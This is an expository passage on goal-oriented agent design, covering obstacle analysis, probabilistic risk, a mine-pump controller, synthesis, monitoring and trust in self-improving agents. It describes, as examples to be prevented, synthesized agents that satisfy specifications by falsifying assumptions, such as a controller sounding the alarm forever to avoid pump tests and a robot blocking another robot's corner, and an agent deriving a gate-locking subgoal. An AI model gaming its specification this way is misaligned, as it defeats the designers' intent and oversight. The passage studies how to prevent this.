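The last kind is the hardest to find by checking a list of beliefs. Suppose the designer measured the methane while the pump was off and found that it rose by 0.2 percentage points a minute. If it rises by 0.5 points a minute during pumping, it goes from 1.2 to 1.5 per cent in 36 seconds. The controller can take 20 seconds to send the stop command and the pump can take another 60 to stop, so the pump may run in critical methane for 44 seconds. An expert checking the same measurements would confirm the 0.2, and would have no particular reason to think of pumping's effect on methane because it isn't on the list.

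Van Lamsweerde and Letier point out in *Handling Obstacles in Goal-Oriented Requirements Engineering* that the information an agent needs may be unavailable, too late, or wrong. If it is wrong, the source may have made a mistake, another agent may have corrupted it on the way, or it may have gone out of date. This applies to people as well as machines. A conscientious reviewer who has the wrong deadline in mind can still return the review late.

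### How small doubts add up

Suppose a proof uses 20 beliefs, each with an independent 99 per cent chance of being true. The probability that all 20 are true is 0.99²⁰, or about 0.82. For 50 beliefs it is about 0.61. So a designer can be nearly certain of each belief and still face a substantial chance that at least one is false.

The goal may hold even if a belief is false, since the inflow may never reach its maximum while methane is present. So if the agent meets its specification, the probability that the goal holds is at least 0.82.

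The beliefs may well not be independent. Heavy rain can both raise the inflow and short-circuit a sensor, and a careless surveyor may have got several figures wrong. If we know only that each of the 20 beliefs has a 1 per cent chance of being false, the probability that all are true can be anywhere from 0.80, if no two are ever false together, to 0.99, if they are always false together. Assuming independence gives 0.82, which is near the bottom of this range, so the assumption is fairly cautious for a long list of beliefs.

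Assuming that failures are independent is risky for backups, because it can understate how often they fail together. Suppose the mine has two water sensors, each of which fails in 1 per cent of floods. If they fail independently, both fail in 1 flood out of 10,000. If every failure comes from a power cut that affects both, they fail together in 1 flood out of 100, so the second sensor is useless.

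### Looking for obstacles

Designers tend to write down goals and expectations as if everyone and everything will do its part. Van Lamsweerde and Letier's method, obstacle analysis, looks for the exceptions before anyone builds the agent. They define an obstacle to a goal G as a condition O that passes two tests, where Dom again stands for the descriptive beliefs:

- O, Dom ⊨ ¬G. If the obstacle occurs, the goal fails.
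- O, Dom ⊭ false. As far as the designer believes, the obstacle can occur.

The second test excludes troubles that cannot occur. For example, suppose a device's goal is to sound an alarm whenever it is running and its pressure is low. A low-pressure alarm that stays off while the device is both running and starting up would violate this goal, but the violation never occurs if the device is never in both modes at once.

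An obstacle is the single-goal version of a boundary condition, the circumstance described earlier in which several goals can't all hold. "Goal" here includes the designer's expectations of people and devices.

For an achieve goal C ⇒ ◊T, the search goes as follows:

1. Negate the goal. This gives ◊(C ∧ □¬T), which means that at some point C holds and T never follows.
2. Find something that T requires, that is, a belief of the form T ⇒ N. If there is none on the list, ask an expert what T depends on.
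3. Replace ¬T with ¬N. Since T can't hold without N, the result, ◊(C ∧ □¬N), implies that the goal fails.
4. Check that the result can occur. If it is still too vague to do anything about, repeat steps 2 and 3.

Steps 2 and 3 are a form of regression, though the reasoning goes backwards through a belief rather than an action. In van Lamsweerde and Letier's example, the goal is that people attend a meeting if the organizer has invited and informed them and the date suits them. Attending requires that the meeting takes place, the date still suits the person on the day, and the person has the right date in mind. So the obstacles include the organizer repeatedly postponing the meeting, something coming up at the last minute, and the person getting the date wrong.

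They recommend starting from goals that already belong to a single agent, because it is fairly easy to list the reasons why a particular pump might not start, while negating "safe transport" yields only "unsafe transport". They also recommend searching exhaustively for ways that safety goals could fail, and less thoroughly for goals that matter less.

A set of obstacles is complete if the goal is certain to hold when none of them occurs:

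¬O₁, …, ¬Oₙ, Dom ⊨ G

In the earlier example, the designer believes that a plane's wheels turn whenever it is moving on the runway. Three obstacles to this are that the wheels aren't out, that they are blocked, and that the plane is aquaplaning. This set is complete only if Dom also contains the belief that nothing else can stop the wheels from turning. Van Lamsweerde and Letier stress that completeness therefore depends on what the designer knows. The method can't guarantee that no obstacle is missing, but asking "What else does a turning wheel require?" is more likely to uncover a missing obstacle than asking whether the list of beliefs looks right.

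Programs can do part of the search. In *Risk-driven Engineering of Requirements for Dependable Systems*, van Lamsweerde describes combining a model checker with a learning program. The model checker finds one run in which the goal fails and another in which it succeeds. The learning program then proposes conditions that are true in the first run and false in the second, and an engineer picks one as an obstacle. The process repeats, assuming that this obstacle doesn't occur, until there are no other ways for the goal to fail. For the goal of mobilizing an ambulance by phone, it found that the crew might not respond, the ambulance might not be ready, and the phone might not work.

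### Choosing a countermeasure

The designer next estimates how likely each obstacle is and how much harm it would do, and looks for countermeasures to the worst. Van Lamsweerde gives examples from an ambulance service:

- *Choose another subgoal.* If crews get lost in unfamiliar areas, the service can send ambulances only to incidents in their own division.
- *Choose another agent.* If the software allocates ambulances that aren't ready, the crews can do the allocation instead.
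- *Prevent the obstacle.* The designer makes its absence a new goal and refines that goal like any other.
- *Make the obstacle less likely.* The service can reward or penalize crews for practices that affect it.
- *Weaken the goal.* The ambulance has to arrive on time unless it breaks down.
- *Restore the goal.* If an ambulance gets lost, the service sends another that is nearer to the scene.
- *Limit the damage.* If a crew takes an order meant for another ambulance, the service at least finds out which ambulance is on its way.
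- *Change the environment.* Crews could send a different ambulance from the one allocated because the order that reached the station gave the location of the incident. If only a terminal inside the allocated ambulance shows the location, they no longer can.

Weakening the goal is among the most common choices, but it deserves the most suspicion because it makes the proof work again without helping the patient whose ambulance has broken down.

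Countermeasures are especially useful for expectations of people, which software can't enforce. In one of van Lamsweerde's railway examples, the driver is expected to stop the train at a stop signal, and one obstacle is that the driver may have become unresponsive. The countermeasure is for the system to check regularly that the driver is responding.

It is best not to settle on a countermeasure too early, because an obstacle that looks minor may threaten other goals that the designer hasn't yet written down.

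### The pump's obstacles

For the mine, we can start with *Response*, the expectation that the pump is running within 1 minute of a command. Its negation is that the command has been on for a minute and the pump isn't running. A running pump requires power, a working motor and an intact cable from the controller, so the obstacles are a power cut, a burnt-out motor and a broken cable. Maintenance records may show how often these happen. As for severity, the mine floods after 24 minutes at the maximum believed inflow of 10, and there is no alarm if there is no methane.

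The belief about the inflow has obstacles too, such as exceptional rain or a miner who digs into an old flooded tunnel.

One new rule deals with several of these obstacles. The controller should sound the alarm if the water has been high for more than 6 minutes and there has been no methane signal. If all the designer's beliefs are true and there is no methane signal, the pump starts within 2 minutes of the water reaching the mark. At most 20 cubic metres are above the mark by then, and the pump removes them within another 4 minutes. So if the water stays high for longer without a methane signal, at least one of those beliefs is false. The controller needs a counter to apply this rule, and the designer has to relax the goal that the alarm starts only when there is a methane signal.

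With an inflow of 20, the alarm now sounds after 6 minutes and the last miner is out after 26. In that time 520 cubic metres have entered and the pump has removed 360, which leaves 160 above the mark, below the limit of 240. The rule still works at an inflow of 23, which would leave 238 above the mark, but not at 24.

The rule is too slow for a pump that doesn't start at all. At an inflow of 10, the mine floods after 24 minutes, 2 minutes before the last miner is out. The designer can fix this with a flow sensor in the pump's outlet pipe. If the water has been high for 2 minutes with no methane signal and the sensor detects no flow, the controller sounds the alarm at once. The miners are then out after 22 minutes.

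The flow sensor is a third input and can fail like the others, so the designer also has to look for obstacles to the countermeasure. For instance, the power cut that stops the pump would also silence the alarm unless the alarm and the controller have a battery. According to van Lamsweerde, the analysis can end when the remaining obstacles are too unlikely to matter or their consequences are acceptable. Each round makes the controller a little more complicated, which is another reason to stop.

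### Putting numbers on obstacles

Cailliau and van Lamsweerde (2013), in *Assessing requirements-related risks through probabilistic goals and obstacles*, calculate how much all the obstacles together reduce the chance of reaching the top-level goal, and compare this estimate with a required probability. In their ambulance example, a British standard requires an ambulance to reach the scene within 14 minutes in 95 per cent of cases.

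The calculation begins with the most specific obstacles. Suppose 20 per cent of ambulances go to unfamiliar areas, 10 per cent have a satellite navigation device that isn't working, and a crew with both problems gets lost 95 per cent of the time. Then

P(lost) = 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.019

An ambulance can also get stuck in traffic (2 per cent) or break down (0.5 per cent). A breakdown always makes it late, and getting lost or stuck nearly always does, so the calculation multiplies each probability by the chance that the obstacle really causes a delay:

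P(late) = 1 − (1 − 0.019 × 0.99)(1 − 0.02 × 0.98)(1 − 0.005 × 1) ≈ 0.043

So an ambulance that sets out arrives on time with a probability of 0.957. The top-level goal also requires the service to allocate an ambulance (0.98) and get it moving (0.989), so the probability of meeting the goal is 0.98 × 0.989 × 0.957, or about 92.8 per cent. This is 2.2 percentage points short of the standard.

By the same calculation, the service would still meet the standard if it faced only one of the three obstacles: getting lost, traffic or a breakdown. Getting lost and traffic together bring it down to 93.2 per cent, so this is the pair to deal with first.

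The larger test was a carpooling system that matches drivers with passengers. Its model has 39 goals and 63 obstacles at the most specific level, and the system was required to serve 95 per cent of ride requests. Cailliau and van Lamsweerde estimated that it would serve about 28 per cent without countermeasures, even though the most likely obstacle, a traffic jam, had a probability of 10 per cent and most had a probability of 2 per cent or less.

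The most likely obstacle wasn't the most damaging one. Traffic jams alone would reduce the success rate to 90 per cent. Drivers get lost in only 6 per cent of cases, but they can get lost on the way to the pick-up point and again on the way to the drop-off point, which would reduce the success rate to 0.94 × 0.94, or about 88.4 per cent. Only six obstacles would cause the target to be missed on their own, but 470 of the 1,953 possible pairs would, and 63 of those pairs contained none of the six.

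The figure of 28 per cent is an estimate, not a measurement. The researchers based the probabilities on their own and their colleagues' experience of carpooling, and they say statistical data should replace these estimates. The ranking of obstacles is probably more useful than the total, though it depends on the same estimates.

The multiplication also relies on the subgoals failing independently. In the ambulance example, a station can receive its orders by fax, which works 90 per cent of the time, or by phone, which works 95 per cent of the time. Cailliau and van Lamsweerde combine these into 99.5 per cent. But if a builder cuts a cable that carries both, both fail. They prove that the subgoals of a complete, consistent and minimal refinement are independent, but only in the sense that no subgoal implies or excludes another. Such subgoals can still tend to fail at the same time.

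Cailliau and van Lamsweerde's *Handling Knowledge Uncertainty in Risk-Based Requirements Engineering* separates three things that a designer is unsure about: whether the requirements and assumptions are adequate and complete enough, whether the system will satisfy them, and whether obstacles will occur. Estimates for known obstacles help with the second and third. But the calculation leaves out any obstacle that nobody has thought of, which amounts to giving it a probability of zero.

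### Agents that make an assumption false

So far the designer's beliefs have been false for reasons unrelated to the agent. An agent can also make them false through its own actions, and an automatically constructed agent may do so because its specification rewards those actions.

Reactive synthesis often works from a formula of the form "if the assumptions hold, then the guarantees hold". This formula is true whenever an assumption is false, so an agent that can prevent an assumption from holding can satisfy the formula without meeting the guarantees.

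Suppose the mine's controller also has to test the pump, with an engineer present. The designer assumes that an engineer visits the pump again and again, and asks for a controller that tests the pump again and again:

□◊ engineer visits → □◊ pump tested

Nobody enters the mine while the alarm is on, so a controller that sounds the alarm forever keeps the engineer out. That makes the assumption false and therefore the formula true, so the controller never has to test the pump.

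Synthesis tools do produce solutions like this. *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis* (Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck, 2019) gives the example of two robots in a maze with two rows of three cells. Walls separate the upper and lower cells at the left and right ends, so a robot can change rows only in the middle. The first robot must keep visiting the top left and bottom right corners. The second robot is part of the environment, and the assumption is that it keeps visiting the other two corners. This assumption is needed because the second robot could otherwise block the middle for ever.

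A synthesis tool called slugs found a strategy that makes the assumption false. Once the second robot has gone up, the first moves into the bottom left corner and stays there, so the second can never visit that corner again. The formula then no longer requires the first robot to visit its own corners, and it stops doing so. The obvious alternative was to take turns, with the first robot waiting for the second to reach its corner before going through the middle.

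Majumdar and colleagues require that the agent always leave the environment a way to satisfy the assumptions made about it. After every finite history that the agent's strategy allows, the assumptions must hold in at least one continuation. This rules out parking in the other robot's corner but allows taking turns. Requiring the agent to guarantee the assumptions as well as the goal would be too strict, because the second robot might never move and the first has no way to make it.

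The designer can't express this requirement as another goal in the same logic, because such goals are about one run at a time. Suppose the second robot never returns to its corner. That is acceptable if it could have returned, but not if the first robot would have blocked it. The record of a single run doesn't show whether it could have returned.

The requirement therefore needs a new algorithm. The usual algorithm for GR(1) games repeats a calculation on sets of states inside three nested loops, and the new one uses four. In both, the number of steps grows at most with the square of the number of states. For the maze, the new algorithm produces the strategy in which the robots take turns.

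In the mine, the same requirement would rule out a controller that sounds the alarm forever. It would still allow one that leaves the alarm off for only one hour a year, because the engineer could visit during that hour every year. A designer who wants more frequent tests has to specify a deadline.

As another precaution, the designer can check the assumptions against Jackson's rule that the designer's beliefs should be true whatever the machine does. "An engineer keeps visiting the pump" breaks this rule because the visits depend on the alarm. "An engineer visits within a week if the alarm is off all week" satisfies it, but the designer then also needs a goal that limits when the alarm may sound.

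### Watching the assumptions at run time

Some false beliefs become apparent only when the agent is running. In 1995, Stephen Fickas and Martin Feather proposed adding code to a running system to collect evidence of whether it is meeting its requirements. The code can warn the people in charge when the environment no longer matches the designers' assumptions, and its records help them redesign the system.

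The 6-minute rule for the pump is a small monitor of this kind. It detects that some belief is false without identifying which one. The inflow may be too high, the pump may be worn, or the water sensor may be stuck at "high". The controller can sound the alarm without identifying the cause, but the engineer needs to know the cause to make the repair.

A monitor can also count how often an obstacle occurs. Van Lamsweerde suggests doing this for obstacles that do little harm, and reconfiguring the system only if they become too frequent. For example, the pump needs no attention if it takes 70 seconds to start once a year, but it should be replaced if that happens every week.

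A monitor can detect only what affects the agent's inputs. Suppose the water sensor is stuck at "low" while the mine fills up. The controller receives the same inputs as in a dry mine. Since its outputs are a function of its input history, it must behave as it would in a dry mine, and no monitoring code can change that. Nor can the controller detect that the visitor is ignoring the alarm, since none of its inputs is about people.

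The remedy is another sensor, such as a second float in the pit or a gate that counts people in and out. If the two floats disagree, the controller can detect that one is wrong, but not which. It would be sensible to act on the "high" reading, because an unnecessary evacuation is better than a flood.

Detection also has to come in time. The 6-minute rule detects a dead pump, but too late for the last miner. If an assumption has no deadline, such as "the mine is free of methane infinitely often", monitoring can never show that it is false. To monitor it, the designer has to replace it with something like "the mine is free of methane for at least two readings in a row every day".

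A monitor only raises the alarm or informs people, and the designer has to decide in advance what it does. An agent that revises its own beliefs would need to do more of the reasoning itself.

### Guarantees about AI systems

Proposals to prove that advanced AI systems are safe depend on beliefs about the environment in the same way. In 2024, David Dalrymple and colleagues described an approach called "guaranteed safe AI", which has three parts: a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings; a safety specification, which describes which effects are acceptable; and a verifier, which proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model. Andrew Dickson objected in the same year that nobody can model the physical world in enough detail for the threats that matter most, so a strong proof about the model wouldn't be a strong guarantee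 about the world. Proponents reply that the model can allow for ignorance by permitting a range of outcomes, all of which the proof then covers. The designer of the pump controller did this by assuming an inflow of 0 to 10 cubic metres a minute. The approach works if the truth lies within the range, so much of the disagreement is about whether anyone can establish such ranges for systems as complicated as a society or a living cell.

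## How much of the reasoning the agent can do itself

The pump controller contains only two rules and one stored bit, so it can't repeat any of the reasoning that produced it. If the inflow doubles, the designer has to work out new deadlines and install new rules. An agent that held the goals and beliefs could do some of this work itself, but it might act on conclusions nobody had checked.

A designer can leave more or less of the reasoning to run time. The table lists five degrees, in rough order.

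| What the agent does at run time | What it needs | What can go wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tests conditions that the designer compiled in advance | Sensors and a fixed program | A situation that nobody foresaw gets the wrong output |
| Accepts goals as orders | A rule for each type of order | An order is harmful or of an unknown type |
| Plans, while reactive rules keep it going | A model of its actions, and time to search | The plan comes too late or is out of date |
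| Chooses among stored plans | Beliefs about the present and a library of plans | A false belief selects the wrong plan, or no plan fits |
| Derives subgoals from top-level goals | The goals, and beliefs about what leads to what | A subgoal serves the goal as stated but not as meant |

The pump's two rules and most of the programs in the earlier sections belong in the first row. They respond quickly, and the designer can examine them in advance, though a program that covers every situation may be too large to store.

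### Taking orders

An agent can receive new goals at run time even if the designer has compiled all its rules. Kaelbling gives a robot the permanent goal of following orders, and two reduction rules:

1. If an order is waiting, achieve the goal it describes. Otherwise, twiddle thumbs.
2. If the order is to move, go to the destination it names. If the order is to stop, come to a stop. Further types of order get further clauses.

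"Follow orders" is a static goal, and "be in room 12" is a dynamic one. The robot treats an order as another perceptual input. The compiler has already computed how to drive to a destination, so the robot only needs to be given the destination at run time.

The programmer has to foresee every type of order. A robot with rules only for orders to move and stop can't obey "fetch the hammer", even if it can drive to the hammer and pick it up.

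Orders can also conflict with other goals. Suppose an engineer orders the controller to keep the pump running for a test, and the methane signal comes on. To handle this, the designer can rank the methane goal above the goal of following orders. Kaelbling mentions Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics as a well-known example of such a ranking, in which a robot must obey people unless obeying would harm somebody.

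To handle a wider variety of goals, the agent can apply the goal-reduction rules at run time. Kaelbling and Rosenschein describe an interpreter that works much like the Gapps compiler, except that when it reaches an "if", it tests the condition and follows one branch, whereas the compiler has to prepare for both outcomes. The interpreter produces a set of actions that suit the present situation. In the earlier example, compiling ten goals could produce over a million merged pairs, but if only one pair per goal applies now, the interpreter merges only ten actions.

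If the rules are fixed and never lead back to themselves, a fixed circuit can interpret them, and its depth is the length of the longest chain of rules. If rules do lead back to themselves, the agent needs a limit on how far it follows them. An agent that learns new rules needs more general machinery, and if it has to respond within a fixed time, it also needs a limit on the number of rules it applies. It could also learn a false rule, which the interpreter would apply just as it applies a true one.

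### A planner beside the reactive rules

Kaelbling believes that the vast majority of what any agent does is routine and needs no sophisticated planning. For the rest, she lets a planner run alongside the compiled program. The planner does a little work on each tick, and until it finishes, its output means "no answer yet". Her rule for being in a room by a certain time is:

1. If the robot has a plan for getting there, it takes the first step.
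2. If it has no plan and time is running out, it drives in the direction of the room.
3. Otherwise, it sits still and waits for a plan.

Gapps treats the planner as part of perception. The planner supplies the information that a certain sequence of actions would now achieve the goal, just as another part of the perception component might signal that a door is open. The rest of the program still produces an output on every tick, however long the planner takes.

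The world may change before the planner finishes, so Kaelbling and Rosenschein have it monitor the conditions on which its plan depends and start again if one becomes false. If these conditions keep changing, the planner may never produce a plan, and the robot has to rely on step 2. The designer should therefore check that driving towards the room is acceptable, since the robot might end up at a wall.

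Some planners improve their answers gradually. A route planner, for instance, can start with any passable route and look for shorter ones. Such a method is called an anytime algorithm because the agent can stop it at any time and use the best answer so far. The agent still has to decide when to stop searching and start the trip.

### Stored plans and new subgoals

Belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents separate what the agent takes to be true, what it wants and what it has committed itself to doing. In many BDI systems, the programmer writes a library of plans, each with an event that triggers it and a condition for using it. AgentSpeak, the language of the Mars robots described earlier, works in this way. In the mine, high water might trigger one of three plans:

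- If the methane signal is off and the main pump works, run the main pump.
- If the methane signal is off and the main pump has failed, run the spare pump.
- If the methane signal is on, sound the alarm.

If the main pump breaks down, the agent updates its beliefs and switches to the spare. This takes little computation because the programmer has already done the planning. Kaelbling says an early system of this kind, by Michael Georgeff and Amy Lansky, is "really not planning at all". If both pumps fail while the methane signal is off, the agent still chooses the second plan, which no longer works, and the library has no plan for that case.

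*Computational Logic Foundations of KGP Agents* (2008) describes agents that can also work out new subgoals. Kakas, Mancarella and colleagues designed these "Knowledge, Goals and Plan" agents to close the gap between logical specifications of BDI agents and the programs that implement them. A KGP agent stores its goals as trees, with a top-level goal at each root and the current plan at the leaves. It can carry out one part of a plan before it has worked out the rest.

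In the paper's example, an agent on a businessman's phone has to get him a plane ticket from Madrid to Denver and a US visa.

1. The agent plans to buy the ticket online. This requires an internet connection and an airline that sells tickets to Denver online. The agent can't bring about either condition, so it checks them.
2. Both conditions hold. The agent buys the ticket and deletes the completed goal together with its subgoals.
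3. It plans to apply for the visa at the embassy, but the application requires an address in the United States.
4. It adopts the subgoal of getting an address, books a hotel in Denver and applies for the visa.

The agent decided to book a hotel without being told to, deriving this subgoal from the visa goal and its beliefs about applications. If the businessman had planned to stay with his sister, the agent would have booked a room he didn't want.

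KGP agents can use priority rules to change their top-level goals as circumstances change. Similar rules determine whether the agent observes, plans or acts next. For simplicity, the model treats every action as instantaneous, so a designer would have to adapt it for a pump that takes a minute to start.

### The alarm button on the underground

A designer can often choose whether an agent reasons from its goals and beliefs at run time or follows rules derived from them in advance. Robert Kowalski, one of the founders of logic programming, compares the two in *A Logical Framework for Combining Goal-reduction, Condition-action Rules and More*. His example is a passenger on the London Underground with one goal and two beliefs about getting help:

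- Goal: if there is an emergency, you get help.
- Belief: you get help if you alert the driver.
- Belief: you alert the driver if you press the alarm button.

The passenger also believes that fires, attacks, serious illnesses and accidents are emergencies. When the passenger sees a fire, they reason forwards to conclude that there is an emergency, and therefore that the goal is now to get help. They then reason backwards from this goal to alerting the driver, and from there to pressing the button.

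The backward steps are the same in every emergency, so the passenger can do them in advance and get a new rule, "If there is an emergency, press the button." If the passenger also does the forward steps in advance, they get four rules, such as "If there is a fire, press the button."

The new rules are faster to use, but they no longer contain the reason for pressing the button. If the button is broken, a passenger who still has the goal of getting help can notice that no help has come and try something else, while a passenger with only the rule has already done everything it requires. If the railway installs a better way to alert the driver, the passenger with the goal adds one belief about it, but the passenger with only the rule needs a new set of rules.

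Besides keeping the goal, the passenger has to notice that nobody is coming and know of another way to get help. A compiled rule can also deal with a failure if the designer foresees it, as the 6-minute rule does for the pump, so keeping the goal is most useful for failures that nobody foresaw.

Compiling also affects how much the agent has to store. One goal and 20 beliefs are enough to cover ten kinds of emergency and ten ways to get help, but the agent would need 100 rules if each combination had its own.

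Kowalski recommends combining compiled rules with reasoning from goals and beliefs. The agent uses the rules for speed. When something goes wrong, it returns to the goals and beliefs, corrects them and compiles them again. This works only if somebody has kept the original goals and beliefs, because nobody could work out from the rule "If there is an emergency, press the button" that the button alerts the driver.

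### What only the designer needs to know

Levesque and Lakemeyer (2007), in *Cognitive Robotics*, ask what a robot has to know about its environment and what only its designer has to know. For the pump, the designer's proof uses the inflow, the size of the pit and the time the miners take to leave, but the controller uses none of these. An agent needs to know a fact only if its choice between actions at run time depends on that fact. A controller that set its own deadlines, for instance, would need to know the inflow.

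Putting beliefs into the agent makes it easier to correct. If a belief about the world turns out to be wrong, the designer can revise it instead of reprogramming the robot. Levesque and Lakemeyer, using Zenon Pylyshyn's term, call such a robot "cognitively penetrable".

An agent may also need to represent what it doesn't know. Levesque and Lakemeyer give the example of an agent deciding whether to use a sensor. The KGP agent looked for an internet connection because it had no information about one. The pump controller doesn't need statements such as "it is unknown whether the tunnel is open", because it reads the same two signals every time.

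Golog, a robot programming language, lets the designer adjust how much the robot works out for itself. A Golog program can list every action, so that the robot only has to carry them out. It can also be a single instruction to keep choosing and doing actions until the goal is true, which leaves the robot to solve the whole planning problem. Between these extremes, the designer can fix most of the steps and leave a gap for the robot to fill, or allow only actions that pass an acceptability test. One automated banking agent was a 40-page Golog program, and Levesque and Lakemeyer think its task would have been completely infeasible as a pure planning problem.

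A robot that starts to act before it has finished reasoning can use what it senses on the way, but it may take a step it cannot undo. For example, it might go through a one-way door and then need a key it left behind. To prevent this, the designer can mark part of a program with a search operator, which makes the robot find a way to complete that part before starting it. The designer might mark the steps involving the door and the key as one part, and let the robot work out the next day's errands later. More search makes such mistakes less likely but slows the robot's responses, which is a serious drawback for a robot that plays football.

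### When thinking longer pays

In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, Russell and Subramanian call an agent perfectly rational if it always takes the action with the highest expected utility, given what it has observed. No real agent can do this outside trivial environments, because working out the best action takes time. They imagine a chess program that always finds the right move but takes 10⁵⁰ times too long.

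They therefore look for the best program instead of the best action. For a machine M and a set of possible environments E, a program is bounded-optimal if it maximizes

V(l, M, E)

over all programs l that M can run. V is the expected utility of what happens when M runs the program, including the effects of any delay.

One of their examples has three decision procedures. Each takes a certain time to recommend an action, and the procedure's quality is the expected reward for that action. The last three columns of the table give the expected reward from running one procedure under different time limits.

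| Procedure | Time | Quality | Deadline known to be at 8 seconds | Each second costs 0.05 | Deadline equally likely at any time from 0 to 10 seconds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quick | 2 seconds | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Medium | 5 seconds | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Slow | 7 seconds | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.35 | 0.21 |

With a known deadline, the best program is the highest-quality procedure that finishes in time. If each second of delay instead reduces the result's value by a fixed amount, the best program is the procedure with the highest quality after subtracting that loss. Thinking for 7 seconds is worthwhile in both cases.

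When the deadline is uncertain, the slow procedure has a lower expected reward than the medium one. The slow procedure has only a 30 per cent chance of finishing in time, so its expected reward is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. The medium procedure has a 50 per cent chance, so its expected reward is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

Running the quick procedure and then the medium one is no better than running the medium procedure alone. The agent has the quick answer from 2 to 7 seconds and the medium answer after that, so the expected reward is still 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25. The early answer helps if the deadline comes between 2 and 5 seconds, but delaying the better answer does equal harm if the deadline comes between 5 and 7.

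### Who judges whether the agent reasons well

Looking for the best program moves a difficult problem from the agent to the designer. Tash (1994), in *Formal Rationality and Limited Agents*, made this point about earlier work by Russell and Eric Wefald. He argued that finding the best program for speed chess on a given computer could be as hard as finding the best moves.

The agent can't take over the whole of this problem, because at some point it has to rely on a simplification it hasn't examined. Tash discusses the philosopher Ian Hacking's example of an agent betting on which of two products of five-digit binary numbers is larger. The agent can guess or do the multiplications, and a higher-level part of it estimates whether multiplying is worth the effort. But making this estimate also takes effort, and the agent doesn't check whether the estimate is worth making. A further level could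 check this, but the same problem would then apply to that level.

Tash concludes that rationality is a relation between an agent and a designer. The designer compares the agent with other possible agents and judges whether this one makes good use of its time. Designers can't judge their own use of time this way, so someone else has to judge the designer as an agent. When a person designs a machine, Tash finds it most natural to hold the person responsible for how well the machine suits its task.

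If Tash is right, an agent that derives its own subgoals still depends on decisions its designer made about how it searches and when it stops.

### What the designer now has to assume

When the designer does all the reasoning, mining experts can check the beliefs and another engineer can check the proof before anyone installs the controller. Leaving reasoning to the agent at run time requires three further assumptions.

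*The agent's beliefs are good enough.* Kaelbling and Rosenschein's subgoaling axiom applies to information, which is true by definition. An agent that merely believes p implies q may adopt p as a subgoal even when p doesn't lead to q.

*Its inferences are sound.* Levesque and Lakemeyer describe a common shortcut, the closed-world assumption, under which the agent treats anything it can't infer as false. This makes reasoning much faster but can lead to false conclusions. If a visitor enters the mine without signing the register, the agent can't infer that anyone is inside, so it concludes that the mine is empty and turns off the alarm. It is safer to use the shortcut only for questions on which the agent has already sensed enough to have complete information.

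The subgoals an agent derives may not serve the goal that the designer meant. Suppose the controller also operates the gate, and its only goal is that no miner is in a flooded mine. It could lock the gate before anyone arrives. Its beliefs would be true and its inference valid, but nobody could work. A designer who saw "lock the gate" on a list of proposed subgoals would reject it and realize that a goal was missing. If the agent derives the subgoal at run time, nobody notices the mistake until the miners arrive and can't get in.

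The designer can reduce the last risk by adding goals, limiting the agent to acceptable actions, or requiring a person to approve unusual subgoals. Each of these removes some of the freedom that made delegation useful.

### Trusting a reasoner whose actions nobody can foresee

If an agent reasons much better than its designer, the designer may be unable to review its subgoals. For example, the designer of a strong chess program can't predict its every move without being able to play as well as it does. The designer can still expect the program to win, but must base this expectation on how it chooses its moves.

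In *Vingean Reflection*, Fallenstein and Soares consider self-improving agents. The first agent has to reason reliably about later versions, even if they are far more intelligent. The title refers to Vernor Vinge, the mathematician and novelist who wrote about how hard it is to predict minds greater than one's own.

An obvious solution is to require proofs. Suppose a designer uses a logical system T, and builds an agent that presses a button only after proving in T that pressing it is safe. The designer wants to show in advance that every button the agent presses is safe, without knowing which buttons those will be. For any button b, the argument would be:

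1. If the agent presses b, then T proves that b is safe.
2. If T proves that b is safe, then b is safe.
3. So if the agent presses b, b is safe.

Step 2 looks harmless, but a theorem by the logician Martin Löb makes it a problem. If T proves "if T proves P, then P", then T already proves P. The theorem applies to consistent systems strong enough to describe their own proofs of arithmetic, and trivially to inconsistent ones. nLab's *Löb's theorem*, an entry in an online mathematics reference, describes it as a generalization of Gödel's incompleteness theorem. A short proof uses Gödel's result that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency:

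1. Suppose T proves "if T proves P, then P".
2. Add "not P" to T. The enlarged system proves that T doesn't prove P.
3. If T doesn't prove P, then adding "not P" to T causes no contradiction. So the enlarged system proves its own consistency.
4. By Gödel's result, the enlarged system must be inconsistent. "Not P" therefore contradicts T, which means that T proves P.

If P is "b is safe", the designer can prove step 2 of the button argument in T only if T already proves that b is safe. If T proved step 2 for every button, it would also prove that every button is safe, including the dangerous ones. The designer therefore can't use T to establish general trust in an agent that reasons with T.

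According to *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff concluded from this that an agent must use a strictly stronger reasoning system than another agent to prove that the other's conclusions will be true. This affects both people who build machines and an agent that reasons about its own future behaviour. If each version of a self-improving agent has to use a weaker system than the last, its standards of proof decline as its other abilities improve.

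The difficulty concerns proof, but people trust one another's reasoning without proof. An engineer might rely on a colleague who has done good work for years. But past successes are weaker evidence when the agent changes itself or enters situations unlike those it has handled before.

In *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, Amin proposes that every change a program makes to itself should carry a proof, which would make it possible to prove properties of the whole system. If a fixed checker examines each proof, the designer has to trust the checker and the property it checks for, rather than everything the program might conclude. The designer still has to choose the right property. If the property is only that no miners drown in the mine, a version that locks the gate to keep miners out would also satisfy it.

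### Subgoals made by language models

Language-model agents routinely derive subgoals at run time. A user describes a task in ordinary language, and the model decides what to do first, often after writing a list of steps.

*Procedural Knowledge Improves Agentic LLM Workflows* (2025) gives a condition for when dividing a task helps. The agent should be more likely to complete all the subtasks than to complete the undivided task:

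P(full task) < P(subtask 1) × P(subtask 2) × … × P(subtask n)

Suppose a task takes ten actions and the agent has a 0.9 probability of getting each one right. Its probability of completing the task is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent. Dividing the actions into two subtasks of five doesn't change this by itself, since 0.9⁵ × 0.9⁵ = 0.9¹⁰. The paper assumes that the model chooses each action more reliably within a subtask because it has less to consider. If the probability per action rises to 0.95, the agent succeeds about 60 per cent of the time. The calculation assumes that completing all the subtasks completes the task, which is what the completeness test checks.

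*SCOPE* (2025) compares a language model's subgoals with hand-written ones in TextCraft, a text-based game in which an agent makes items out of ingredients. The language model suggests subgoals once, at the start, and a separate agent learns to use them. The success rate was only 2 per cent higher with the hand-written subgoals.

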